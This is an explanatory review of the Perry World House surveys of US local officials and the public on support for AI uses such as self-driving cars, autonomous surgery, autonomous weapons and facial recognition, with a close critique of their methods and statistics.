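# Perry World House surveys on AI adoption: the attitudes of US local officials and the public

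## Who was surveyed, and what were they asked?

The Perry World House surveys examine which uses of artificial intelligence (AI) people accept, whether familiarity with it raises support, and whether experience helps people judge when to follow a machine's advice. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher on defence technology, carried them out with several co-authors between 2018 and 2025. They questioned US local officials, US adults, adults in nine countries and cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. By AI they mean machines doing tasks that people once thought needed human intelligence. Much of the work is about autonomous systems, which do a task with little or no human input once someone starts them, such as self-driving cars or weapons that find their own targets.

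Perry World House, the university's institute for global affairs, dates from 2015, according to the student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2020). It describes its mission as applying the university's scholarship to pressing world problems. Horowitz directs it, and he served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, according to his Perry World House biography, *Michael C. Horowitz*. Kahn was a research fellow there before moving to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Julia Macdonald, then at the University of Denver, and Jacquelyn Schneider, then at Stanford, joined them for the surveys of the US public. Macdonald and Schneider had earlier written together about battlefield views of unmanned aircraft. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Minerva Research Initiative, the Pentagon's social science programme, paid for part of the work on those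 surveys.

### Why ask local officials?

Before 2020, many surveys had asked the public or AI researchers about AI, but few had asked the people who would regulate it. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, give two reasons for starting with local government. First, the United States leaves many decisions to states, counties and cities that other countries make nationally, so local officials will regulate AI and also decide whether their own police forces and offices use it. They already faced such decisions about facial recognition in policing. Second, local officials influence public opinion, because most citizens cannot follow every policy issue and so take cues from leaders they regard as relevant.

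The federalism argument is the stronger of the two. The evidence for cues comes largely from national politics, with climate change as the main example, and few residents probably know what their county supervisor thinks about surgical robots. But even the federalism argument covers only part of the questionnaire, since Horowitz and Kahn also asked about AI in the use of military force, and town councils have no say in that.

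### The two samples

CivicPulse, a nonprofit organisation that surveys American public officials, put the questions to 690 local officials in October 2020; 555 finished the survey and 135 answered only some of the questions. CivicPulse's *Polarization in America* (2025) describes how the organisation recruited for a later survey, which also covered school boards. It kept a list of the top elected officials and governing-board members in townships, municipalities and counties of at least 1,000 people, drew names at random and emailed them a link. If the 2020 survey recruited in much the same way, a major strength is that it invited officials at random, although they still chose whether to reply.

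The officials who replied were on average between 55 and 60 years old, and a third were women. To address missing answers, Horowitz and Kahn put the blocks of questions in random order, then re-ran their main analysis on only the respondents who had completed everything. The results were substantively the same. This is a good check on the effect of people giving up halfway, but it can't account for officials who never opened the email, and those with no interest in technology may well have been among them.

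The public sample came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that the polling firm YouGov conducts online around US elections. Everyone answers a common set of questions, and each research team can buy a further set for a sample of 1,000 people. Horowitz, Kahn, Macdonald and Schneider bought a set in 2018 and repeated their questions in 2020.

Most respondents belong to YouGov's panel, which people join by choice, earning points towards gift cards, as Schaffner and Kuriwaki explain in *Frequently Asked Questions*. To make its sample resemble the country, YouGov currently draws a random set of target people from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, according to the Cooperative Election Study's *About & Methodology*. For each one, it then finds the available panellist closest in age, race, gender, education and voter registration. The resulting sample resembles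 the country on those traits but may differ on others. This matters for a survey about AI because people who fill in online questionnaires for points are probably more at ease with computers than people of the same age and education who don't.

Weighting corrects imbalances that remain after matching. Women were 58% of the 2018 respondents but are about 51% of American adults, so an analyst could restore the balance by counting each woman as roughly 0.88 of a person and each man as roughly 1.17. Real weights adjust for several traits at once, but they can only correct imbalances in measured traits.

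Horowitz and Kahn weighted the officials' answers and found that this made no material difference. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), the main paper on the public surveys, presents its results as unweighted in one passage and describes the regressions as weighted in another. This ambiguity matters little, because the paper also reports that the weighted and unweighted results agree.

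The 2018 and 2020 respondents were different people. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2022) note in *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* that the design was not a panel, meaning a survey that returns to the same respondents. Comparing two separate samples can show whether opinion changed in the country as a whole, but not which people changed their minds. If half the sample backed self-driving cars in each year, for example, it could be that nobody changed their mind, or that a fifth of Americans came to support the cars while another fifth stopped supporting them. With 1,000 people a year, chance differences between the samples can also easily shift the gap between two percentages by about four points, so a change of two points means very little.

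### "Imagine that..."

The central questions in the public survey were about technology that was not yet fully developed. The question on cars begins "Imagine that automotive technology has advanced" and describes vehicles that drive themselves with little or no human input. Respondents then said whether they strongly or somewhat supported or opposed this development, with no middle option. Similar questions covered surgery by autonomous systems, weapons that select and fire on targets once activated, and automated responses to cyber attacks.

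This kind of wording is useful because respondents all consider the same hypothetical machine, whether or not they have read about a recent crash. From their answers, we can learn something about whether people welcome the idea of machines doing the job.

The question specifies only that the car drives itself, not how safely it drives, what it costs, or who pays when it hits someone. One respondent may picture a flawless car and another a 2020 car with the steering wheel removed, and the two could give opposite answers while agreeing about everything that matters. An answer of "somewhat support" expresses an attitude to a possible future and is only a very loose guide to behaviour, such as how the same person would react to a proposal to test driverless taxis on their street next spring.

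The researchers partly filled the gap by asking, after each support question, how worried respondents were about safety and, for cars, how likely they would be to ride in one. These questions separate support, which is approval of a technology as public policy, from willingness to use it. The distinction is less clear for the military technologies. Ordinary people do not operate autonomous weapons, so the researchers instead asked whether respondents would support using them in a mission of high importance to national security. In the printed questionnaire, the cyber defence question is about how *likely* people would be to use the technology, but the answers run from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Comparisons of support and use are therefore most reliable for cars.

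The officials answered on five-point scales. Horowitz and Kahn describe 1 as strong support and 5 as strong opposition, but they treat higher averages as more supportive, so they evidently reversed the numbers before the analysis. They asked about cars and surgery, willingness to ride in a self-driving car, and nine other uses of AI, ranging from disaster planning to prison sentencing. They also invited officials to explain their views on cars, surgery and algorithmic bias in their own words. Two coders sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as safety or human control.

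The researchers deliberately left some terms undefined. One of the nine uses was surveillance of criminal suspects, including by facial recognition. At *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations webinar for state and local officials, an audience member asked Horowitz what counted as a criminal, and whether a parking ticket would be enough. Horowitz replied that the survey had not defined the word because the researchers wanted officials to apply their own communities' definitions. That choice is defensible, but two officials who gave the same answer may have approved rather different things.

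### How the researchers measured familiarity

Both studies summarize familiarity with AI in a single score, the AI index. Respondents earned one point for each item that applied to them.

| Item | Officials, 2020 | Public, 2018 | Public, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI at home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses AI at work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses AI-based services to choose music or films | 1 | – | 1 |
| Spots the false statement about AI | – | – | 1 |
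| Spots the method that is not supervised learning | – | – | 1 |
| **Range of the index** | **0–3** | **0–2** | **0–5** |

The first quiz question offered four statements about AI, and the false one was that machine learning is not a type of AI. The second, which was much harder, listed four statistical techniques and asked which was not an example of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers. The correct choice was principal component analysis, which finds patterns in data without such labels. The others were decision trees, linear regression and naive Bayes. Someone who has never taken a statistics course can only guess, with a one-in-four chance of being right. A person who guesses on both questions scores half a point on average. *Adopting AI* acknowledges that the quiz may have been too difficult.

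The other items have a different weakness because they depend on people recognising AI when they use it. In 2020, a person might have relied on a spam filter and a navigation app and still sincerely answered that they used no AI at home or at work. The music and film item names Pandora and Netflix as examples, so a Netflix subscriber who had never thought about algorithms could score a point because of the hint. The index therefore measures a mixture of use, awareness and, in one survey, test-taking skill.

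Most respondents to the 2020 public survey scored low on the AI knowledge index. Of the 1,000 respondents, 294 scored 0 and 354 scored 1, while 43 scored 4 and three scored 5, so any statement about Americans who are highly familiar with AI rests on very few people. The three versions of the index also contain different items, which means their scores are not equivalent. For this reason, the researchers decline to compare the effect of AI knowledge between 2018 and 2020.

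### What a survey of this kind can establish

In both the officials' study and *Adopting AI*, the researchers surveyed people and looked for patterns in their answers, without changing anyone's experience of AI. They mainly used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome, here support, varies with one factor while holding others constant. In the public survey, the factors held constant included age, gender, race, education, party and use of ridesharing apps.

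Holding those factors constant rules out some explanations for the link between familiarity and support, but not all. People who love gadgets may both use AI more and support it more, with neither causing the other. Or people who already approve of AI may be more likely to try it. A questionnaire of this design cannot distinguish these explanations from familiarity producing support, so its findings are associations.

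An experiment could show cause and effect, because the researcher assigns treatments at random. The team's later studies, in which people identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm, are experiments on how people respond to that advice. The COVID-19 paper stretches the term when it calls the interval between the 2018 and 2020 surveys a "natural experiment" on the ground that no development in autonomous systems drew public attention in those two years. Other things in American life also changed between the two autumns, so comparing the surveys can't isolate the pandemic's effect.

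### Reading a coefficient

Regression results are reported as coefficients. In the 2020 public survey, for example, support for self-driving cars ran from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), and the coefficient on the AI index was 0.093. If two people match on all the other factors in the model but one scores one step higher on the index, the model predicts that this person's support will be 0.093 points higher. If they are three steps apart, the predicted difference is 3 × 0.093, or about 0.28 points, which is about 9% of the support scale's three-point range.

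The figures in *Adopting AI* imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.14 per step. That is well above zero, but the true association could be about 50% smaller or larger than the estimate. All the factors in the model together account for only a fifth of the variation in how keen people are on self-driving cars.

The papers often turn such coefficients into percentages, which are easy to misread. *Adopting AI* reports that moving from a low to a high level of AI knowledge brings a "9% increase" in support for self-driving cars. This figure appears to be the coefficient for a single step, 0.093, multiplied by 100. Three steps would also shift support by about 9% of the scale's range, but only because the scale is three points wide. The figure does not mean that 9% more people support the technology. The paper likewise turns gender coefficients of 0.42 for cars and 0.46 for surgery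 into a relative decline of 40% among women, although a gap of 0.42 points is 14% of the scale.

The officials' study also presents coefficients as percentages. Horowitz and Kahn report that each step on their index is associated with 0.235 points more support for self-driving cars, on a scale four points wide, or about 6% of the range. They also write that frequent users of ridesharing apps were 23.5% more supportive than others. The matching digits may be a coincidence or a mistake. Either way, the 23.5% looks like another coefficient and should not be read as a share of officials.

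## Which uses of AI do local officials and the public support?

In 2020, US local officials supported using AI to help plan for natural disasters but opposed using it to decide prison sentences. Horowitz and Kahn asked them about nine such uses and compared the answers by net support, the percentage of officials in favour minus the percentage against.

| Use of AI | Net support among officials |
|---|---|
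| Planning for the impact of natural disasters | +45 |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects, including by facial recognition | +20 |
| Responding to 911 calls | +18 |
| Use of military force | −12 |
| Hiring and promotion of local officials | −25 |
| General monitoring of civilians for illegal behaviour | −27 |
| Decisions about prison sentences | −32 |

Net opinion was also negative on the ninth use, decisions about the organ transplant list. Officials could answer "no opinion", so the scores don't show how many of them held a view. A score of +20 could mean that 60% were in favour and 40% against, or that 35% were in favour, 15% against and half had no opinion.

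Most of the accepted uses involve collecting or analysing information, while most of the rejected ones involve deciding what happens to somebody. The clearest comparison is between two military uses, where watching targets scored 50 points higher than using force. Officials also opposed using AI for decisions about sentencing, promotion and transplants, all of which concern a particular person.

General monitoring of civilians doesn't fit this pattern, because it is also a way of collecting information. Support for monitoring seems to depend on who is monitored. Net support was 47 points lower for monitoring the general population than for monitoring suspects. Emergency calls are also hard to classify, since "responding to 911 calls" could mean transcribing them or choosing which ambulance to send.

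Self-interest may explain some of the opposition to AI in hiring. The question concerned the selection and promotion of local officials, so respondents were judging a use of AI that might one day affect their own careers. Horowitz and Kahn were not surprised that they disliked it. The same people might object less to an algorithm that screens applicants for warehouse jobs.

This is all interpretation after the fact, because the nine uses differ from one another in many ways at once. A cleaner test would change only the AI's role, for example by asking half the officials about AI that recommends a sentence to a judge and the other half about AI that sets the sentence itself. The 2020 wording, "decisions about prison sentences", covers both.

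### Why officials preferred cars to surgery

On a five-point scale, officials' support averaged 3.14 for self-driving cars and 2.96 for surgery by autonomous systems. Both averages are near the midpoint of 3, so opinion was close to evenly balanced on each use.

This order is right only if Horowitz and Kahn reversed their scale so that high numbers mean support, which they almost certainly did. If high numbers meant opposition, women, less educated officials and people who had never used AI would be the most supportive of self-driving cars. That would contradict most earlier research and the same team's surveys of the public.

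Officials worried about the safety of both technologies, but they worried more about cars, even though they preferred them to surgery. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because a car crash can kill pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, whereas a failed operation harms only the patient, and surgery is dangerous anyway. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. In the public survey, the question about car safety mentions passengers, other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, while the question about surgical safety mentions only patients. If officials saw similar wording, the car question reminded them of more potential victims.

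That explains the worry but not why officials supported self-driving cars more than autonomous surgery. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that officials had heard more about self-driving cars. The officials' written explanations suggest another possible reason. Their most common themes for cars were safety, the effect on society and technical reliability, while for surgery they were reliability, safety and human values. Some officials probably felt that a machine should not operate on people, however well it performed.

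### The reasons officials gave

The coders assigned up to three themes to each written answer and recorded whether each theme counted for or against AI. Horowitz and Kahn then compared how often different groups used each theme.

On cars, officials with no experience of AI (a score of 0 on the AI index) made up 40% of respondents but 60% of those who wrote about control, so they were a little over twice as likely as other officials to raise it. They also made up half of those who wanted more information. Officials with the highest scores wrote more about politics and regulation, and less about control or technical reliability.

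In answers about surgery, by contrast, officials without AI experience mentioned control less often than expected from their share of respondents and relied more on personal experience. Officials with high AI scores were 22% of those who answered but only 7% of those who cited personal experience. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that AI users better understood how hospitals might use the technology and so had less need to rely on anecdotes.

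But on algorithmic bias, AI users were the ones who drew on personal experience. A simpler explanation is that people write about what they know. Officials who had never knowingly used AI had still been in hospitals, and AI users could describe their own dealings with algorithms.

Women were a third of the sample but only 17% of the officials who made legal, regulatory or political points about cars, so they were less than half as likely as men to make them. They also cited personal experience less often than men and effects on society slightly more often. On surgery, they wrote more about control and less about society. Some categories may contain only a few dozen answers, and Horowitz and Kahn report no significance tests for these comparisons, so small differences deserve little weight.

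### The public's view of four technologies

Respondents in the public samples answered on a four-point scale with a midpoint of 2.5. The averages below come from *Adopting AI* and the percentages from the COVID-19 study.

| Technology | Mean, 2018 | Mean, 2020 | In favour, 2018 | In favour, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 2.35 | 2.41 | 48% | 50% |
| Autonomous surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | 45% | 38% |
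| Autonomous cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 | 58% | 47% |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | 41% | 31% |

Another passage of the COVID-19 study puts support for cyber defence at 59% and 48%, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusions.

Whether the public prefers cars or surgery depends on the measure. In 2020 the two averages were almost the same, yet 50% of people supported the cars and only 38% the surgery, because an average also reflects how strongly people feel. Opponents of the cars must have felt more strongly than opponents of surgery, or supporters of surgery more strongly than supporters of the cars. A higher percentage supported the cars in both years, which is the measure that would matter to a politician counting votes.

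Weapons came last in both years, as the researchers had predicted. They explain this by pointing to general ethical concerns, films such as *The Terminator* and public campaigns against "killer robots". Nobody asked the respondents for their reasons, so these explanations are conjecture. Neither autonomy nor a connection with national security can explain the hostility to weapons, because cyber defence was the most popular of the four technologies in 2018, and the question on it also described systems that need no human input after activation.

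Autonomous weapons also differ from the other uses of AI in that they kill people. Respondents were more concerned about the danger these weapons pose to civilians than about any other safety issue they were asked about, with an average answer of about 1.6 on a scale from 1 (extremely concerned) to 4 (not at all concerned).

Respondents were more favourable when the question specified a military mission highly important to US national security. In 2020 the average was 2.03 for weapons in general and 2.31 for such a mission. In 2018 the averages were 2.20 and 2.37. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that people set ethical concerns aside when the need seems severe.

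The results can also be read another way because the two questions are worded differently. The general question asks whether people welcome the existence of these weapons, whoever has them, while the mission question specifies who would use them and for what. Someone could wish that nobody had invented autonomous weapons and, without contradiction, still want the United States to use them in an emergency. Even so, the average stayed below the midpoint.

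### Did COVID-19 raise support?

The pandemic gave people a new reason to want machines in place of humans. A driverless taxi or an automated surgeon would spare them contact with someone who might be infectious, and autonomous weapons could keep soldiers out of crowded ships and barracks. Horowitz and colleagues tested whether support for such uses rose as a result, or whether attitudes hardly changed because the technology had not noticeably improved.

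Support for the cars rose by two points, which could easily be chance. Support for the other three technologies fell by 7 to 10 points, more than chance would easily produce. Neither prediction included a drop that large across such different technologies.

The researchers think it plausible that fear of hospitals explains part of the fall in support for AI in surgery. However, support for its use in cyber defence fell even more, and cyber defence has almost nothing to do with infection. Whatever reduced support for cyber defence may also have reduced support for surgery.

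One exception was respondents who had lost a friend or relative to COVID-19, about 16% of the 2020 sample. Their support for autonomous surgery averaged 2.51, against 2.35 among everyone else. The difference persisted after the researchers controlled for education, income, party and experience with AI. They describe the bereaved as 19% more likely to support the technology, but this is probably another coefficient reported as a percentage. If so, the difference is 0.19 points, or about 6% of the scale's range.

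They think people who had seen the disease up close understood the risk to patients and hospital staff. That may be true, but a death in the family is only a rough indicator of experience with hospitals.

The comparison also does not show that bereavement *raised* support. The average for the whole 2018 sample was 2.48, almost the same as for the bereaved in 2020, so support seems to have held steady in this group while it fell among others. But the two surveys questioned different people, so we do not know what the bereaved would have answered in 2018.

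### Supporting a technology and using it

Horowitz and Kahn compared each official's support for self-driving cars as policy with their willingness to ride in one. About half (51%) gave matching answers, 39% supported the cars more than they would use them, and 10% were more willing to use them than to support them. That last group came mainly from communities with fewer college graduates. The researchers suggest that these officials may have expected their constituents to object.

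Horowitz and Kahn give two possible explanations for the gap. Officials' willingness to ride may show what they really think, in which case the policy question overstates their support. Or, as regulators, they may have been trying to be open-minded about a technology they didn't yet trust with their own lives.

The second reading is more convincing, because people can sincerely support allowing something they would not choose for themselves. Many people who would never ride a motorcycle do not want to ban them. The wording may also have created some of the gap. In the public survey, only the support question asks people to imagine more advanced technology, so respondents could have pictured a perfected car when answering it and a 2020 prototype when asked about riding in one.

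The public also supported self-driving cars more than it was willing to ride in them. Average support was 2.35 in 2018 and 2.41 in 2020, while average willingness to ride was 2.14 and 2.19.

The evidence on surgery is much weaker. Horowitz and colleagues write that willingness to undergo autonomous surgery fell, but their figures rise from 2.078 in 2018 to 2.319 in 2020, so the years were probably swapped. Their printed questionnaire also has no question about this willingness, and the closest one is about AI allocating scarce healthcare resources. The questions on weapons and cyber defence do not clearly measure personal use either, so only the questions on cars provide sound evidence of a gap between support and personal use.

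A separate experiment suggests that people can also support a use of AI more than they trust it. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"*, Sarah Kreps and colleagues (2023) showed Americans descriptions of AI technologies with randomly varied features. The technologies included armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. Support exceeded trust most clearly for police surveillance, which was also the most popular use.

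Kreps and colleagues attribute this to several beliefs, among them that later versions will be more trustworthy, that the benefits outweigh the risks, and that holding back means missing out. Their term for the paradox refers to willingness to use a technology, but for police surveillance that means approving of someone else using it. Their result is therefore closer to what the Perry World House team calls support, and it doesn't conflict with the finding that people are reluctant to ride in the cars they endorse.

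### Local government after 2020

*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two later surveys of elected local officials, again with random samples from CivicPulse. The first surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the second surveyed 504 in spring 2023, after it. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Across both years, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 62% expected more innovation.

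Three of their policy questions cover uses similar to those Horowitz and Kahn asked about. More officials opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition, but 55% wanted stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions, and 52% wanted bias audits when employers use AI in hiring. Each official was asked about five of the fifteen policies, chosen at random, so roughly 340 officials answered each question.

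These answers are consistent with the 2020 ranking, in which officials accepted AI for surveillance of suspects and rejected it for sentencing and promotion, but they don't establish a trend. An official may dislike facial recognition yet oppose banning it, or may want audits of hiring algorithms because they expect the algorithms to spread. Growing demand for regulation also does not imply falling support for AI, since people may accept a technology more readily once it is regulated.

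Hatz and colleagues also found that 57% of officials thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half felt too uninformed to make them. These findings somewhat weaken the case for surveying local officials as future regulators of AI, but many officials may have misjudged how soon AI would reach their offices.

More recent research has focused on the workplace. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) presents a MissionSquare Research Institute survey of state and local government employees. *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, from ICMA, the professional association for city and county managers, describes MissionSquare research on 2,000 public employees. Nearly half already used AI tools at work, many of them without formal direction.

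Tech Policy Press' *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* reports an even wider gap between practice and policy in a survey of smaller local governments. Two-thirds of respondents used generative AI (which produces text and images on request) for work at least monthly. More than a quarter used free personal accounts for work, yet most had no policy on generative AI. The respondents do not represent the whole country.

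For *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State about AI. According to NYSAC's summary, *New Research*, the leaders were most comfortable using AI for internal work and for giving residents information. This again suggests that officials prefer using AI to provide information rather than to make decisions, though the sample is so small that each respondent accounts for about two percentage points.

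These surveys can't be combined into a single trend because they asked different people different questions. Horowitz and Kahn asked local officials which uses of AI they approved of, Hatz and colleagues asked elected officials about rules and consequences, and the workplace surveys asked staff what they did with AI. An employee's use of a chatbot to draft letters doesn't show whether they support using AI in prison sentencing. The respondents to ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, a 2024 survey with 635 responses, were mostly chief administrators, who run local governments day to day.

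GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a more recent poll by a San Francisco advocacy group, measured support for allowing driverless vehicles to carry passengers on the city's roads. Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025. One city's results can't represent the whole country, but San Francisco residents were judging a service on their own streets, while the 2018 and 2020 respondents had to imagine one.

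## Does familiarity with AI make people more willing to adopt it?

Horowitz and colleagues' familiarity hypothesis is that people who use AI and know about it will support more uses of it. San Franciscans grew more favourable to driverless vehicles while living alongside them, which seems consistent with this. In 2020, Americans who used AI supported most applications more than those who didn't. But greater knowledge of AI did not come with greater support for most applications, which makes it doubtful that familiarity works by helping people understand the technology.

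### Why familiarity and delegation might matter

The familiarity hypothesis draws on older research about technology. People learn from experience what a machine can do and where it fails, and they gain the confidence to judge for themselves. Doctors who were at ease with computers in the late 1990s, for example, were more likely to adopt computerised healthcare. Horowitz and Kahn also cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 57% of people who had heard a lot about self-driving cars said they would ride in one, compared with 38% of those who had heard a little and 23% of those who had heard nothing.

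Horowitz and colleagues made an exception for autonomous weapons. They did not expect everyday experience of AI to raise support for them, because most people know these weapons only from films and the news and will never operate one.

The delegation hypothesis is that people accept an autonomous technology more readily when they already leave the task to someone else. To accept a self-driving car, someone who drives everywhere has to give up driving and trust a machine to do it, while an Uber passenger already lets someone else drive. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expected users of ridesharing apps to be more supportive of self-driving cars. They also expected autonomous surgery to be more popular than self-driving cars, because everyone already leaves surgery to someone else. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes the failed predictions harder to explain away.

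### Using AI mattered, but quiz scores mostly did not

Among officials, each additional point on the AI index was associated with 0.235 points more support for self-driving cars and 0.165 points more for autonomous surgery. An official with the top score of 3 would be about 0.7 points more favourable to self-driving cars than an otherwise similar official with a score of 0, a difference of 18% of the support scale's range.

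The table gives coefficients for the public in 2020, on a scale that spans three points. Horowitz and colleagues ran the regressions with the whole index and then with each of its parts in turn. Bold coefficients are statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero.

| Predictor | Cars | Surgery | Cyber defence | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
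| AI index, per step | **0.093** | **0.100** | **0.061** | −0.012 |
| Uses AI at home or work, per place | **0.158** | **0.200** | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| Uses AI to choose music or films | **0.196** | **0.200** | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| Quiz, per correct answer | 0.019 | −0.004 | 0.042 | **−0.143** |
| Ridesharing before the pandemic | **0.185** | **0.089** | 0.094 | **0.146** |

Members of the public who used AI were clearly more supportive of autonomous cars and surgery, but support barely varied with quiz scores. Including the quiz in the public's familiarity index therefore weakens the index's link to support. Each step up the full index went with an increase in the public's support for autonomous cars of 3% of the scale, half the increase among officials, whose index had no quiz. For AI use at home or work alone, the public's increase was 5%.

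The index has no overall link with support for autonomous weapons because its parts are related to support in opposite ways. AI users were slightly more supportive, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level. But each correct quiz answer went with 0.143 points less support, so someone who got both questions right would be almost 0.3 points less supportive than someone who got both wrong. The paper's text reports only that knowledge did not go with greater support. The result is consistent with GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, which found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can be more worried about particular risks or uses.

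Horowitz and colleagues suggest that guessing on such a hard quiz may have hidden a real association between knowledge and support for cars and surgery. But the same people's scores predicted their opinions on weapons, so the scores can't have been pure guesswork. If knowledge raised support for cars as much as it lowered support for weapons, the quiz would probably have shown it.

The pattern would also appear if approval leads to use, rather than use to approval. People who like AI will try it at home, but they don't learn what supervised learning is just by liking AI. The answers to the question about music and films are harder to explain this way, since few people subscribe to Netflix because they like AI. But people who like AI may be more willing to count Netflix as an example of it.

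Experience with AI could also make people more willing to adopt it by making them comfortable with it, even if they don't learn how it works. Most drivers, for example, are used to engines they don't understand. The familiarity hypothesis would then be right, but not for the usual reason, which is that understanding a technology leads to trust. Horowitz and Kahn present their results as consistent with that reasoning, but their index includes no measure of understanding.

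### What predicted officials' opinions better than AI use?

AI use was a significant predictor of officials' support for five of the nine further uses: hiring and promotion, the transplant list, disaster planning, 911 calls and military surveillance. Age was also significant for five, though a slightly different set. Concern about algorithmic bias was significant for all nine, and preferring information gathering to privacy was significant for all but disaster planning. These results, from Horowitz and Kahn's own table, contradict their claim that experience with AI was the most consistently significant predictor. The table uses a lenient 10% significance threshold, so a stricter test could only shorten these lists.

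The paper's abstract lists facial recognition among the applications that officials familiar with AI favoured more, but the table shows no significant link between familiarity and support for it. Horowitz and Kahn report links for all three predictors with cars and surgery. With those two included, AI use is linked to views on seven of the eleven applications, and concern about bias is linked to views on all eleven.

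AI use may nevertheless explain more about why officials hold the opinions they do. An official who worries about biased algorithms already has a low opinion of AI, so their opposition to using it to sentence people is hardly surprising. Controlling for such worries may also have hidden part of the influence of AI use. Using AI might make officials less worried about bias and therefore more supportive, and a regression that holds worry constant would exclude this indirect effect.

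The four applications with no significant link to AI use were facial recognition, general monitoring, prison sentences and military force. All four give the state power over people. Perhaps using AI makes people comfortable with it as a tool without making them comfortable with the police or the army having it. But only about 420 to 445 officials answered each of these questions, so the study could easily have missed a modest association.

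### Gender, age, education and party

In the public survey, women were 0.42 points less supportive of self-driving cars than similar men, which matches the difference associated with four or five steps on the AI index. The gap was about as large for surgery and slightly smaller for cyber defence (0.37 points), but only 0.13 points for weapons, which men disliked too. The gaps were much the same in a separate analysis of 142 people with more AI experience, so they don't arise simply because men use AI more.

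Horowitz and colleagues describe the effect of age as very small, which is misleading because the coefficient is for a single year of age. For cars it is −0.009, so a 70-year-old would be about 0.37 points less supportive than a similar 30-year-old, which is nearly as large as the gap between women and men. Among officials, however, older respondents were more supportive of both cars and surgery. Horowitz and Kahn think this may be partly because the sample's average age was high.

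In both studies, more educated respondents were more favourable to self-driving cars and AI in surgery. Party differences varied by use. Republicans were less supportive of self-driving cars in both studies, and in the public survey strong Republicans scored 0.44 points below strong Democrats. But Republicans were more favourable to autonomous weapons. Among officials, Republicans were also more favourable to AI for facial recognition and military force, while Democrats were more favourable to AI for 911 calls and transplant decisions. Much of the partisan gap looks like ordinary disagreement about policing and defence.

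The text of the public study probably has the direction of the race effect wrong. According to the text, non-white respondents were substantially less likely to support autonomous weapons and cyber defence. But the race variable in the study's table equals 1 for white respondents, and its coefficient for weapons is −0.46, which means white respondents were less supportive. The coefficient for cyber defence is not significant.

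These differences may not hold for AI in general. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviews of many studies found inconsistent or no effects of age and gender on trust. In one study, women trusted a robot police officer more than men did, but in another, of older adults, men trusted robots that help with care more than women did.

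### Does taking an Uber prepare people for self-driving cars?

The raw figures on ridesharing look impressive.

| Ridesharing before the pandemic | Respondents | Support self-driving cars | Would ride in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 564 | 42% | 32% |
| A few times a year | 234 | 63% | 50% |
| A few times a month | 89 | 67% | 58% |
| A few times a week | 33 | 64% | 64% |
| Almost every day or more | 13 | 62% | 85% |

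Support is 21 points higher among people who used ride-hailing apps a few times a year than among people who never used them, and it is about the same among more frequent users. This is consistent with the delegation hypothesis, which concerns whether people have ever let someone else drive. Any other trait that separates people who have taken an Uber from people who haven't could explain the pattern equally well. The regressions control for age and city living but not for income, which the survey recorded.

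Even with those controls, the ridesharing coefficient for cars is 0.185. Horowitz and colleagues describe ridesharing as a yes-or-no variable, but its values in their summary statistics run from 1 to 5, so 0.185 is probably the difference associated with a one-step increase in ridesharing frequency.

However, ridesharing also predicts support for other technologies. The coefficient for autonomous weapons is 0.146, almost four-fifths of the one for cars, even though using Uber doesn't prepare people to let a machine choose whom to shoot. The difference between the two coefficients could easily be due to chance. General openness to new technology, or a taste for risk, would explain the results for cars, surgery and weapons, whereas delegation explains only the result for cars.

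The officials' study contains better evidence for delegation. Frequent ridesharing users were more supportive of self-driving cars, but ridesharing did not significantly predict support for any of the nine other uses. The results may differ from the public survey's partly because the officials' regressions controlled for worries about bias and privacy. Those controls could have accounted for the general attitude to technology that ridesharing seems to reflect in the public survey.

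People without a driving licence offer another test, because they already depend on others to drive them. The 123 such respondents averaged 2.52 on support for self-driving cars, against 2.37 for licence holders, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horowitz and colleagues reply that there were too few non-drivers and that some may have health problems that also limit how useful a self-driving car would be to them. Both points are fair, and with so few people a difference would have to be about 0.2 points to be statistically significant. However, in the regressions people without a licence were slightly more favourable to all four technologies, and no more so for cars than for weapons, so the difference, if real, may have little to do with driving.

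The prediction about surgery failed too. Officials preferred the cars, and members of the public who had never used ridesharing did not significantly prefer either. Horowitz and colleagues respond that driving is an everyday activity and a driver can take back control at any moment, whereas surgery is rare and the patient may be unconscious. Most adults have experience as both driver and passenger, which is not true of surgeon and patient. They add that leaving surgery to a surgeon may not count as delegation, because training and professional rules settle in advance who does what.

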